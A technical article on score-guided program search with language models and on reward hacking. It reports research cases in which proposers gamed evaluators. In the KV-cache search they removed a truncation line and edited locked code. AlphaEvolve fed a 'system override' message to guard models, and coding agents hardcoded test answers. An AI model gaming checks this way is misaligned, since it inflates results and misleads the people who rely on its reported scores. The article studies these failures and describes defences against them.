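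Besides errors and failed tests, the teacher also saw a correct solution when another attempt at the same question had succeeded. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with the evaluator's output alone, 42.6% with the solutions alone and 48.3% with both. The benefit was large for the bigger Qwen3 models and slight for the smaller ones, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older series did worse than with GRPO. This suggests that a weak proposer might gain little from failure cases, or even do worse with them.

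### Making the score finer

The best defence of scores is that a designer can make them more detailed. In the factorisation task, a wrong answer could earn partial credit equal to the number of correct entries at the start of its list divided by the length of the correct list. For the input 8, Program A's answer of [2, 4] would earn 1/3, because it matches only the first of the three correct entries. Averaged over all eight inputs, Program A scores 0.75, Program B about 0.77 and Program C 0.625. This breaks the three-way tie and ranks Program B, which is one edit from correct, first.

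Google Cloud recommends this approach in its guidance on writing evaluators for AlphaEvolve. Its example is a program that plays matches in a tournament. If the score is the number of wins, many programs tie and the search reaches a plateau. The guidance therefore adds the points scored within matches as a tie-breaker:

score = matches_won + w × (points_scored / points_possible), with w < 1.

The fraction never exceeds 1, so with w < 1 the bonus is always worth less than one win. With w = 0.5, a program that wins three matches with 70% of the points scores 3.35, and one that wins four with 30% scores 4.15, so the program with more wins ranks higher. With w = 5, they score 6.5 and 5.5, and the search favours the program that wins less often. The points then become a new proxy for success, which the search can raise at the expense of winning. Google Cloud warns that a badly weighted sub-signal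 leads to this kind of reward hack.

The partial credit for factorisation has the same weakness. A program that returns [2, 2, 2] for every input gets only one of the eight answers right, but its average credit is about 0.56 because its opening entries match the whole correct list for 2, 4 and 8 and part of the list for 6, 12 and 30. The first program in the search, which returns its input inside a list, gets two answers right but averages only 0.25. Using partial credit only to break ties would rank these two programs correctly. But a poor measure could still steer the search towards programs that are hard to improve, because it would influence which programs become parents when the number of correct answers is equal.

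A finer score can remove many plateaus, but it does not explain a failure. Even a number with enough bits to record every test result may not help the proposer. For example, Program B's pass/fail vector, 11101001, is 233 when read as a binary number. A proposer that did not know the encoding could not use that number, and it would be arbitrary as a score. Even with an ordinary score, a model may not notice the difference between 0.0000001 and 0.00000001, so Google Cloud advises rescaling very small scores to a range such as 0 to 100.

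The guidance also recommends giving the language model the individual sub-scores so it can reason about trade-offs. These are a simple form of structured feedback, and they can indicate which way a program needs to change. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) tested them on programs that control ten agents in two simulated worlds. In one of these, Cleanup, the agents collect apples, which grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. Too little and too much cleaning can produce the same average reward but need opposite corrections, a problem Gallego calls "feedback aliasing".

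One version of the prompt included the previous program and its average reward. The other added four measures: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Efficiency was the total reward on another scale, so only three of the measures were new. Low sustainability would indicate too little cleaning, and low equality would indicate that too many agents were bearing the burden of it.

| World and model | Efficiency with reward only | Efficiency with sub-scores |
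|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

In Gathering, where agents only collect apples and can attack each other, the reward already pointed towards the right correction, and the sub-scores made almost no difference, as aliasing predicts. In Cleanup, programs written with sub-scores also adjusted the number of cleaners to the level of pollution, while those written from the reward alone used fixed roles. But each condition had only three runs, and the ranges of results in Cleanup overlapped. The prompt with sub-scores also defined each measure in words, and these definitions may have suggested strategies regardless of the values.

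Sub-scores offer little protection if a program interferes with the evaluator that computes them. In a separate test, Gallego instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five attacks on the simulated environment. Some raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social measures.

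## How search for a high score departs from the goal

The attacks in Gallego's test raised the reward by interfering with the simulated world, which nobody wanted the agents to do. Milder forms of this problem can arise in any search guided by a score, because the score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. In program search, the goal is correct behaviour on every input the program is meant to handle, but the evaluator tests only some of those inputs and may have flaws. The proxy gap is the difference between a program's score and how well the program meets the goal. Proxy optimisation means raising the score in ways that do not advance the goal.

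### What opens the gap

For a program p, write s(p) for the score the evaluator reports, f(p) for the program's real accuracy on the visible examples, g(p) for its accuracy on all intended inputs, and u(p) for how well it does everything the user wants, on the same scale. The gap then splits into three parts:

s(p) − u(p) = [s(p) − f(p)] + [f(p) − g(p)] + [g(p) − u(p)].

| Part of the gap | Failure | Example |
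|---|---|---|
| s(p) − f(p) | Evaluator exploit: the program scores well through a flaw in the evaluator | A program edits the file of expected answers |
| f(p) − g(p) | Overfitting: the program does better on the visible examples than on other inputs | A lookup table |
| g(p) − u(p) | Omitted aim: the score leaves out something the user wants | A correct program that is too slow to use |

Held-out tests can reveal overfitting, but they do not reveal an exploit if the same flawed evaluator scores them, or show that a program is slow unless somebody times it.

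The factorisation task shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the user wants to factorise the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000.

| Program | Visible score | Correct from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A2, which divides out every 2 and appends the rest | 7/8 | 388 |
| B, which lists each distinct prime once | 5/8 | 608 |
| C, extended to a table of all eight examples | 8/8 | 8 |
| A correct program | 8/8 | 1,000 |

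A2 is a genuine attempt to solve the problem, yet it scores higher than a program that handles far more numbers. It gives the correct answer when a number is a power of 2 multiplied by at most one odd prime. Seven of the eight visible examples have that form, but fewer than 40% of the numbers up to 1,000 do.

### Picking the best of many

Search can also inflate a score by chance. Suppose each of N candidates has an independent, even chance of passing any test, so its accuracy on the intended inputs is 50%. The chance that at least one candidate passes all eight visible tests is

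1 − (1 − 1/2⁸)ᴺ,

which is about 4% for 10 candidates, 32% for 100 and 98% for 1,000. The table gives the average visible score of the best candidate.

| Candidates | Best score on 8 tests | Best score on 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 76% | 58% |
| 100 | 91% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 66% |

The winner's real accuracy is 50% in every case, so it would score about 50% on a fresh set of tests. The inflation shrinks with more visible tests and grows with more candidates.

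Real searches differ from this calculation in three ways. Candidates vary in quality, so a high score is usually some evidence of a better program. A child program also shares most of its parent's code, so a thousand related programs have fewer independent chances to score well by luck. But a proposer with access to the visible examples can tailor programs to them, which inflates the score much faster than luck does.

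### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that a search can exploit. They wrote it for reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In terms of programs, f is hackable with respect to g if there are two candidates p and q such that

f(p) < f(q) and g(p) > g(q).

B and A2 are such a pair, because A2 has the higher visible score and B factorises more numbers.

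Their main example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen can at most cancel out a difference in the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to tests that count equally, if programs can pass any combination of them. Hiding one test leaves the visible score unhackable, but hiding two makes it hackable however many tests remain visible, because a program could pass one more visible test and fail two more hidden ones.

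Skalse and colleagues also proved that when policies may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A random policy can mix behaviours in any proportion, so if two non-constant reward functions rank any policies differently, some change in the mixture raises one and lowers the other.

A program search considers a finite number of candidates, usually deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, but nothing in their proof suggests that accuracy on a given set of examples is one. They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. In program search, a designer could restrict which code the proposer may edit or stop the search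 earlier.

The definition is strict, as they acknowledge. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever come across it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an alternative that starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if

J(π*) < J(π₀),

where J is the true reward, π* is the policy that does best on the proxy and π₀ is the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

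For factorisation, the base could be the first program in the search, which returns its input inside a list and so is correct for the 168 primes up to 1,000. A search that ended with the eight-entry table would count as hacking, because it would have done worse than this base. A search that ended with A2 would have improved on the base, even though it didn't choose B.

### Program repair before language models

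Program searches produced high-scoring but incorrect programs even before language models wrote the candidates. GenProg, a system from around 2010, repaired bugs in C programs by making random edits and keeping the versions that passed more tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found patches that produced the right outputs on the tests for only 18 of the 55 bugs, and correct patches for only two.

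The other 37 came from flaws in the evaluator. Some test scripts, for example, checked whether a program exited normally but not what it printed. The 16 bugs whose patches passed the tests but were wrong are cases of overfitting. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg. Random edits found these shortcuts, so a search can depart from its goal even if its proposer is not clever and has no intentions.

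### Exploits in searches with language models

A language model stores intermediate values for every token of its prompt in the KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory when prompts are long. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for programs that decide which tokens to discard. Each program's score was the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, after the program had compressed the cache.

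Two of the runs by Poudel and colleagues produced programs that scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with no compression. The scores looked suspiciously close, so the researchers inspected the tokens and found that both programs kept all of them. The proposer had deleted the end of one line, the part that cut the ranked list of tokens to the permitted number, and the evaluator never checked how many tokens the programs returned. With that line restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

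A later, longer run exploited the same gap. In round 1,073, its best program was genuine and scored about 90.7 at 83% compression. By round 1,264, a program that discarded nothing had replaced it, scoring about 95.6, and the search did not keep the genuine program. This time, the proposer had rewritten code that was marked off limits by comments in the file. The default prompt did not mention those markers, and the software that applied the edits did not enforce them.

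More tests of the same kind would not have helped, since the first two programs scored 95.6 on both the full benchmark and the fraction used during the search. The policy that Poudel and colleagues eventually adopted discards tokens as it should, without exploiting the benchmark, and scores 84.6 on RULER. But it does worse at understanding long documents, an aim that the RULER score barely reflects. In an exploratory test with questions about long books, it scored 0.10 at 88% compression, against 0.36 for an existing method.

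Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) observed a similar "cheating phenomenon" when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. For instance, some conditions had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but the verifier checked them only at a list of points. For other problems, they designed the evaluator to block shortcuts they could foresee. When searching for seven cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube, which prevented the search from using nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors.

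In one experiment, the evaluator used cheap language models to play three guards, whom the evolved program had to question to find a $110 prize. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards answered complicated questions unreliably. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself", and later programs told the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully. The last of these earned the full $110. The guards' unreliable answers had lowered the score of the legitimate strategy, so an exploit could score higher.

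Georgiev and colleagues also describe a case of overfitting. They prompted AlphaEvolve for a program that, for every n, covers an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. The evaluator tested only values of n that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those values but performed inconsistently on others.

Information accidentally left in the inputs can have the same effect as a flaw in the scoring. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search for a function that ranks the states of a geometric procedure by their mathematical features. Some early programs instead relied on time-dependent signals, such as a count of the objects the procedure had created so far.

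### Measurements on coding agents

These cases don't indicate how common the problem is. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests check combinations of features that the written specification also requires. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code write candidate programs, and an outer search keeps or refines them. The table gives three of the resulting programs.

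| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that stores the answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |

The search chose the 2,900-line table of answers over the genuine compiler because the table had a higher visible score. Deliberate tricks like this were rare, and most of the gap came from programs like the database, whose features worked separately but not together.

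The gap was larger for bigger programs and weaker models. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. With Claude Code, the average gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies. Neither longer searches nor additional visible tests reliably reduced the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

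Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, which seems too broad. The held-out tests are also harder, so an agent that builds each feature as intended but fails to make the features work together will show a gap too. The figures are better evidence that visible scores overstate quality than that agents deliberately game them.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, tried to separate these explanations by inspecting the solutions. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit. Nine of the problems had ambiguous tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table gives the share of problems on which each agent hardcoded answers to the tests or wrote a heuristic, a partial solution that exploits patterns in the tests.

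| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Heuristic, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Heuristic, 9 ambiguous problems | 11.1% | 22.2% | 0% |

The sample is only nine problems, so a rate of 44.4% means four cases. But the difference between clear and ambiguous problems is large for all three agents, and it fits the experiment with the guards. Agents took shortcuts much more often when the evaluator rejected honest work.

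Held-out tests also missed some of these shortcuts. In three cases, a heuristic from Claude Code passed both the visible and held-out tests because the test cases covered the problem's inputs poorly. Gabor and colleagues report that a language model that read the code detected clear cases of hacking more reliably than held-out tests did.

Newer models can find many more flaws in evaluators when told to look for them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 look for ways to pass 1,968 tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%) without seeing the code that checked their work. This figure measures how many evaluators have exploitable flaws, but provides little evidence of how often a model would exploit them unprompted.

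### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Researchers often use Goodhart's law to explain why search for a high score departs from the goal. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They describe a regulator who cannot observe the goal and so selects on a metric. In program search, the designer is the regulator and the score is the metric.

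In the **regressional** case, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest-scoring of many candidates also selects for favorable noise, which inflates the winning score. Program search fits this description imperfectly because a deterministic program gets the same score every time it runs. The error comes from the choice of visible examples, which usually stays fixed throughout the search, so repeating the tests does not average it out.

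Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) says Bayes' rule makes it the easiest kind to beat. These positions are compatible because Bayes' rule improves the estimate of a program's accuracy without changing which program the search selects. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, a program that passes all eight tests has an expected accuracy of 90%, and so does every other program with that score.

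The size of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very good outcomes, the highest values of M occur with lower values of G. This result does not apply directly to an accuracy score, which cannot exceed 100%. The two C compilers still follow the same pattern, since the table of answers had a gap of 97 points and the genuine compiler had a gap of 10.

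In the **extremal** case, selection pushes the metric into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among honest attempts at a compiler, passing more tests generally means a better compiler. Above the scores the proposer can reach honestly, the top programs may be of a completely different kind. In code search, such programs can also appear at ordinary scores. Program C, for example, is a lookup table that scores only 5/8.

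In the **causal** variant, someone changes the metric without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. Editing a test file is a close match, except that in Manheim and Garrabrant's account the regulator makes the change, while in program search the proposer writes the edit and the designer only sets up the selection.

In the **adversarial** case, another agent with different goals acts on the metric. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this. AlphaEvolve's plan to attack the guards suggests that models could by 2025. However, a proposer may not have goals of its own, since it is prompted to raise the score. Its behavior is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed the snakes.

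One edit can fit several of these descriptions. In the KV-cache search, the proposer may have left out the line by accident, with the program then selected for its higher score. The proposer may also have removed the line because it lowered the score. The finished program looks the same either way, but the cause matters for prevention because a proposer that looks for flaws in the scoring may find another after the designer fixes the first.

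### What a single number adds

The gap between score and goal in these cases comes mainly from what the evaluator measures rather than from the use of a scalar reward, so reporting the same measurements in more detail doesn't close it. The extended version of Program C and a correct program both have the pass/fail vector 11111111. The SQL database passed every visible test, so there were no failure cases to report. In the KV-cache search, separate scores for RULER's 13 tasks would have looked as good as their average. A count of the tokens kept would have exposed the exploit, even though it is also a scalar.

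The agents that Gabor and colleagues studied also received more than a score. The test script gave them the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, and some of them still hardcoded answers. The experiment had no comparison group without these details, so the results don't show whether the details made hacking more or less common.

A scalar reward also hides which tests a program passed, so the totals for A2 and B do not show that only B factorises 30.

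A scalar score also lets a gain in one quantity offset a loss in another. Suppose the score is quality minus 10 points for each broken rule. A program with a quality of 90 and two broken rules scores 70, which beats a program with a quality of 60 and no broken rules. Raising the penalty to 20 points reverses the order, but a program with a quality of 110 and two broken rules would still win. Treating any program that breaks a rule as invalid prevents this. Poudel and colleagues adopted this approach after finding the exploits, and Georgiev and colleagues gave invalid arrangements a score of minus infinity in several of their problems.

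A vector avoids such trades only until the system has to choose a parent or a final program. A search can then exploit the rule used to make that choice. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several metrics leads to similar dynamics.

### Preventing exploits

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, covers three risks:

- The search may raise one sub-score in a weighted sum and ignore the others. The remedy is to lower that sub-score's weight, which may take two or three trial runs.
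- The search may find it worthwhile to break a rule and accept the penalty. The designer should raise the penalty substantially and, if that fails, state in the prompt that such solutions are invalid.
- The search may find inputs that make the evaluator return artificially high scores. The guide recommends fixed random seeds and a check of the winners on held-out data.

It also recommends several general checks. The evaluator should reject programs that use certain system functions, confirm that code outside the editable block is unchanged, and run each program twice to see whether the output changes. A program that finishes within microseconds has probably hardcoded its answers.

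Each check covers only some of the known cases. Held-out data exposes the compiler that stored its answers, but not the programs that kept the whole KV cache. Checking the locked code for changes would have caught the later KV-cache exploit, but not the earlier ones, which changed code the proposer was allowed to edit. Checking the number of tokens returned catches all the KV-cache exploits, but only if the designer thinks to include that check.

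Zhong and colleagues automated this work with three language-model agents. One attacks the evaluator, another patches it, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. The success rate of publicly known attacks fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast GPU code, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench, whose tasks vary more. The third agent's check matters because an evaluator that is too strict can push a search towards shortcuts, as the ambiguous problems did.

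Google Cloud also advises keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the model cannot see. Showing the model failure cases partly undermines this separation, because they reveal some of what the evaluator checks.

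## What structured failure feedback contains

Designers can choose how much of an evaluator's results to include in the proposer's prompt. More detailed feedback gives the proposer more information, but the evaluator has to do more to produce it.

### From a score to a diagnosis

The table lists seven reports on Program A, roughly from least to most informative. Program A divides an even input by 2 once and appends whatever is left.

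| Kind of feedback | Report on Program A | What the proposer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 5/8 | How good the program is |
| Sub-scores | 3/3 on 1 and the primes, 2/5 on other numbers | Which group of inputs causes trouble |
| Pass/fail vector | 11111000 | Which tests it failed |
| Failure case | For 8 it returned [2, 4] instead of [2, 2, 2] | How one output went wrong |
| Counterexample | For 9 it returned [9], and 9 is not prime | A violation that a checker found |
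| Cluster of counterexamples | It fails on every multiple of 4 above 4 | How far one fault extends |
| Diagnosis in words | It divides by 2 only once | Which code to change |

The order is not strict, because a sub-score for running time contains information that no pass/fail vector has, and a wrong diagnosis may be worse than no diagnosis.

A failure case requires a known correct output, while a counterexample requires a specification of what every correct output must satisfy and a checker that looks for violations. For factorisation, the specification could require a list of primes in ascending order whose product is the input. A checker could then reject the output [9] for the input 9 without being given the correct output.

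Checkers don't always return a usable counterexample. According to *ExVerus* (2026), feedback from Verus, a tool for proving that Rust code meets its specification, is often too coarse to show why a proof failed. The paper's system therefore generates counterexamples in terms of the source code.

Clusters of failures are even harder to produce. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, asked language models to infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Their checker finds where the proposed pattern and the correct one disagree, and merges strings that expose the same disagreement. For example, it can merge the ten strings from S0#run to S9#run into S[0-9]#run. The checker can do this because an algorithm can compare any two regular expressions exactly. No algorithm can do that for programs in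 general, so a designer would have to group program failures by a rougher measure of similarity.

### Self-criticism and rewards for steps

A language model can also write a diagnosis without any evidence from a run. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method that *Beyond Prompt or Skill?* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises, a model revises its work using its own feedback. If the model misunderstands the task, its critique may contain the same misunderstanding. Structured failure feedback starts from an evaluator's result, so even if a model writes the explanation, the explanation has to account for a recorded failure.

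Some systems also have a tool check the model's explanation. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) applies this to loop invariants, statements that remain true each time a loop repeats and that verification tools need for proofs. When a proposed invariant fails, the system asks the model for a step-by-step proof of the condition that failed. A second model translates the proof into formal logic, and the system checks the translation and returns any errors to the first model. This feedback is better grounded than self-criticism, although a translation mistake could still make it misleading.

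*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) presents TopoVerus, which falls in between. Given a failed Verus proof and the verifier's error message, a model writes its own counterexample, a rationale and a repaired proof in one pass. Training favours counterexamples that help the model write a proof that passes. The only evidence from outside the model is therefore the original error message and the verdicts on repaired proofs during training.

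Process supervision rewards intermediate steps. A checker judges each step of a model's reasoning, usually with a label or a number. This can locate a mistake in the reasoning that led to a program, while a failure case records what the finished program did. The two kinds of feedback can disagree, since a model can reason badly and still write a correct program. The loop-invariant system combines them by checking the steps of a proof and returning the errors as text.

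### How DIO-Agent passes failures on

DIO-Agent reveals its visible examples in stages, and Dong and colleagues describe its feedback as follows:

1. The evaluator runs a candidate on the current examples, which are all those revealed so far, and on a replay set sampled from earlier stages.
2. It returns the accuracy on each set and a small number of failures from both, including wrong outputs and runtime errors.
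3. The system attaches these records to the program.
4. In later rounds, it puts them in the prompts for the program's descendants, together with a chain of feedback inherited from earlier ancestors.

Each stage contains all the examples from earlier stages, so the replay set repeats examples already in the current set. Running a deterministic program on them again produces no new results. The replay set probably still affects the prompt, because drawing failures from both sets makes the prompt more likely to include regressions, which are old examples that a recent edit has broken.

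The failures do not decide which programs survive. For that, DIO-Agent uses one number:

S(p) = Acc(p) − λ_c Ω_comp(p) − λ_h Ω_hard(p).

Here Acc is accuracy on the current examples. Ω_comp measures complexity, for instance by program length, and Ω_hard measures memorisation, for instance by how much the code overlaps with the examples. Both weights, λ_c and λ_h, default to 0.1. The formula does not include accuracy on the replay set.

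If both measures run from 0 to 1, each penalty is at most 0.1, less than the 0.125 that one of eight examples is worth, but the two together can outweigh one example. The score of a table of all eight answers could fall from 1 to 0.8, below the 0.875 of a program with seven correct answers and no penalties. But a table that got two more examples right than a program that computes its answers would still score higher.

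### The entries for Programs A and C

Programs A and C have the same score and the same pass/fail vector, so they show what the failure cases add. Suppose the final stage introduces 12 and 30, and the replay set contains 2, 4 and 8. A's parent returned its input inside a list. In a form like DIO-Agent's, the entry for A would be:

```
Current examples: 5 of 8 correct
Replayed examples: 2 of 3 correct
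Failures
  Input 8:  expected [2, 2, 2], returned [2, 4]
  Input 12: expected [2, 2, 3], returned [2, 6]
  Input 30: expected [2, 3, 5], returned [2, 15]
Inherited from parent
  Input 4:  expected [2, 2], returned [4]
  Input 6:  expected [2, 3], returned [6]
```

If the parent of Program C, the lookup table, was a smaller table with only 1, 2 and 3, the entry for C would be:

```
Current examples: 5 of 8 correct
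Replayed examples: 2 of 3 correct
Failures
  Input 8:  expected [2, 2, 2], returned []
  Input 12: expected [2, 2, 3], returned []
  Input 30: expected [2, 3, 5], returned []
Inherited from parent
  Input 4:  expected [2, 2], returned []
  Input 6:  expected [2, 3], returned []
```

Each of A's wrong answers starts with a correct factor and ends with 4, 6 or 15, which can be factored further. The proposer can infer that the program should keep dividing what is left, and that 2 cannot be the only divisor, since 15 is odd. DIO-Agent's prompt also ranks kinds of edit from simple to complex, and one of them changes an "if" to a "while", which is what the division by 2 needs.

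C's failures have nothing in common except the empty list. The inherited cases suggest that the last edit only added 4 and 6 to the table, and the easiest next edit is to add 8, 12 and 30, whose answers are in the feedback. A good proposer might instead abandon the table and start again. DIO-Agent's prompt includes an instruction not to match whole inputs or build lookup tables. That instruction would have to prevent the shortcut here, because the failure cases make it easier.

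### Choosing the cases

A designer has to decide how many failures to show. Dong and colleagues' evaluator for the final tests records up to three. Showing too few can hide a fault. For example, an entry for A that listed only 8 and 12 would not reveal the missing divisors.

Too much detail can also make results worse. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) reports that adding raw counterexamples to prompts for loop invariants often had this effect, particularly for smaller models. The prompts already contained a compact record of the invariants that the verifier had disproved.

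Grouping similar failures makes better use of limited space. A's failures fall into two groups, missing repetition (8 and 12) and missing divisors (30), so one case from each would show both faults in two lines. Shou and colleagues apply this idea in Sparo, which improves a model's written instructions rather than code. Sparo keeps a pool of past examples and clusters them by features of the input and the error. To find evidence for an edit, it searches clusters that resemble the current failures, ranks the examples within each by similarity and recency, and draws from the clusters in a balanced order. The model that writes the edit therefore receives several failures of the same type, which makes it more likely to find a general repair.

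Sparo also shows successes from the same clusters. These "success anchors" are meant to discourage edits that break solved cases. For example, one possible edit to Program A fixes case 30 but breaks case 4. An entry that listed only failures would omit case 4, while a success anchor could show the proposer that it has to stay correct.

Old failures also go out of date. A's inherited cases include 4 and 6, which A already handles. If the prompt did not label these as the parent's failures, the proposer might try to fix something that works. Sparo avoids this by storing examples without permanent labels. Before each edit, it reruns the current program on the pool and sorts the examples into failures and successes.

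On CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships, Sparo worked best with a pool of 96 examples, or 24% of the training set. Shou and colleagues suggest that smaller pools held too little evidence, while larger ones may have included redundant or outdated cases. Removing the pool lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 62.9% on CLUTRR and from 84.7% to 80.7% on ProofWriter, a test of deduction. These results come from small language models answering questions, and they do not separate the effects of clustering and the success anchors.

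Sparo also withholds some failures from the model. It uses part of a cluster to write a new instruction and the rest to test whether the instruction helps. The same method would suit program search. If the proposer saw A's failure on 8 but not its failure on 12, an edit that fixed both would probably be more general than one that fixed only 8.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that programs are correct, built a similar loop long before language models could write code. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner proposes a program and a verifier searches for an input on which the program violates the specification. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to a list of examples and proposes a program that handles all of them. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the search ends.

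As Jha and Seshia explain in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), the original method started from a "sketch", a program with gaps for the learner to fill, and used another program as the specification. Suppose a sketch for factorisation divides out every number from 2 to k and then appends what is left. The learner must choose k so that the program works for all inputs up to 1,000. It always picks the smallest k that handles its examples, and it starts with k = 2, which is Program A2.

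| Counterexample the verifier returns | Sequence | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest wrong input | 9, 25, 49, 121, 169, 289, 361, 529, 841, 961 | 10 |
| The largest wrong input | 1000, 994, 989, 961 | 4 |

Which failures a verifier returns can matter more than how many it returns. Both searches end with k = 31, but if the verifier had returned 961 first, that one counterexample would have been enough, because 961 is 31 × 31 and has no divisors between 1 and 31.

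Jha and Seshia studied whether the choice of counterexample affects which programs a learner can eventually find when there are infinitely many candidates. If the learner can store every example, the smallest counterexamples let it find the same programs as arbitrary ones. Restricting counterexamples to sizes smaller than a known correct example makes the method weaker. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) defines an earlier version of this restriction, in which the verifier returns nothing if all the counterexamples are too large. For instance, the sketch with k = 5 factorises every number below 49, so a verifier limited to inputs up to 30 would find no counterexample.

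When the learner has limited memory, neither size-restricted nor arbitrary counterexamples are better overall, since each type lets the learner find some programs that the other does not. These results concern whether the learner eventually succeeds, not how quickly, and they assume it follows a fixed procedure for using its examples.

*AutoCedar* (2026), on writing access-control policies, points out that a classical learner can rule out every candidate that fails an earlier counterexample. A language model only reads the counterexample, so its next program can fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes returned patterns that contradicted examples in their prompts. They therefore check each pattern against all earlier counterexamples before sending it to the main checker, and ask the model to try again if it fails. If the retries run out, the system keeps the pattern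 with the best score, based half on valid syntax and half on the share of counterexamples the pattern classifies correctly. As in DIO-Agent, the model receives detailed failures, but the system uses a single number to choose among candidates.

### Old and new evidence

Failure feedback can restate the visible examples or add evidence that the search did not have before. DIO-Agent's failure cases only restate visible examples, because its prompt already lists the current examples with their correct outputs.

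One way to tell the difference is to check whether the feedback rules out any program that fits all the visible examples. Program A's failure on 8 rules out no such program. For example, it doesn't distinguish the eight-entry table in Program C from a correct program, because both return [2, 2, 2] for 8. If a checker adds that 9 should give [3, 3], that feedback rules out the table.

New evidence can also distinguish programs that the visible examples cannot. A checker that returned the smallest input each program gets wrong would return 8 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. Input 5 is not among the visible examples, and only C gets it wrong, so it distinguishes C from A even though the two programs have the same pass/fail vector.

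A system can obtain new evidence without a full specification. In the "distinguishing inputs" method that Jha and Seshia describe, a tool starts with a program that fits the examples, then looks for a second program that also fits them but gives a different output on some input. Someone who knows the right output for that input can then rule out at least one of the programs. Dong and colleagues tested a related method in which the model chose the inputs and a hidden correct program supplied the outputs. The model started with two examples and could add two more each time its program passed all the existing ones.

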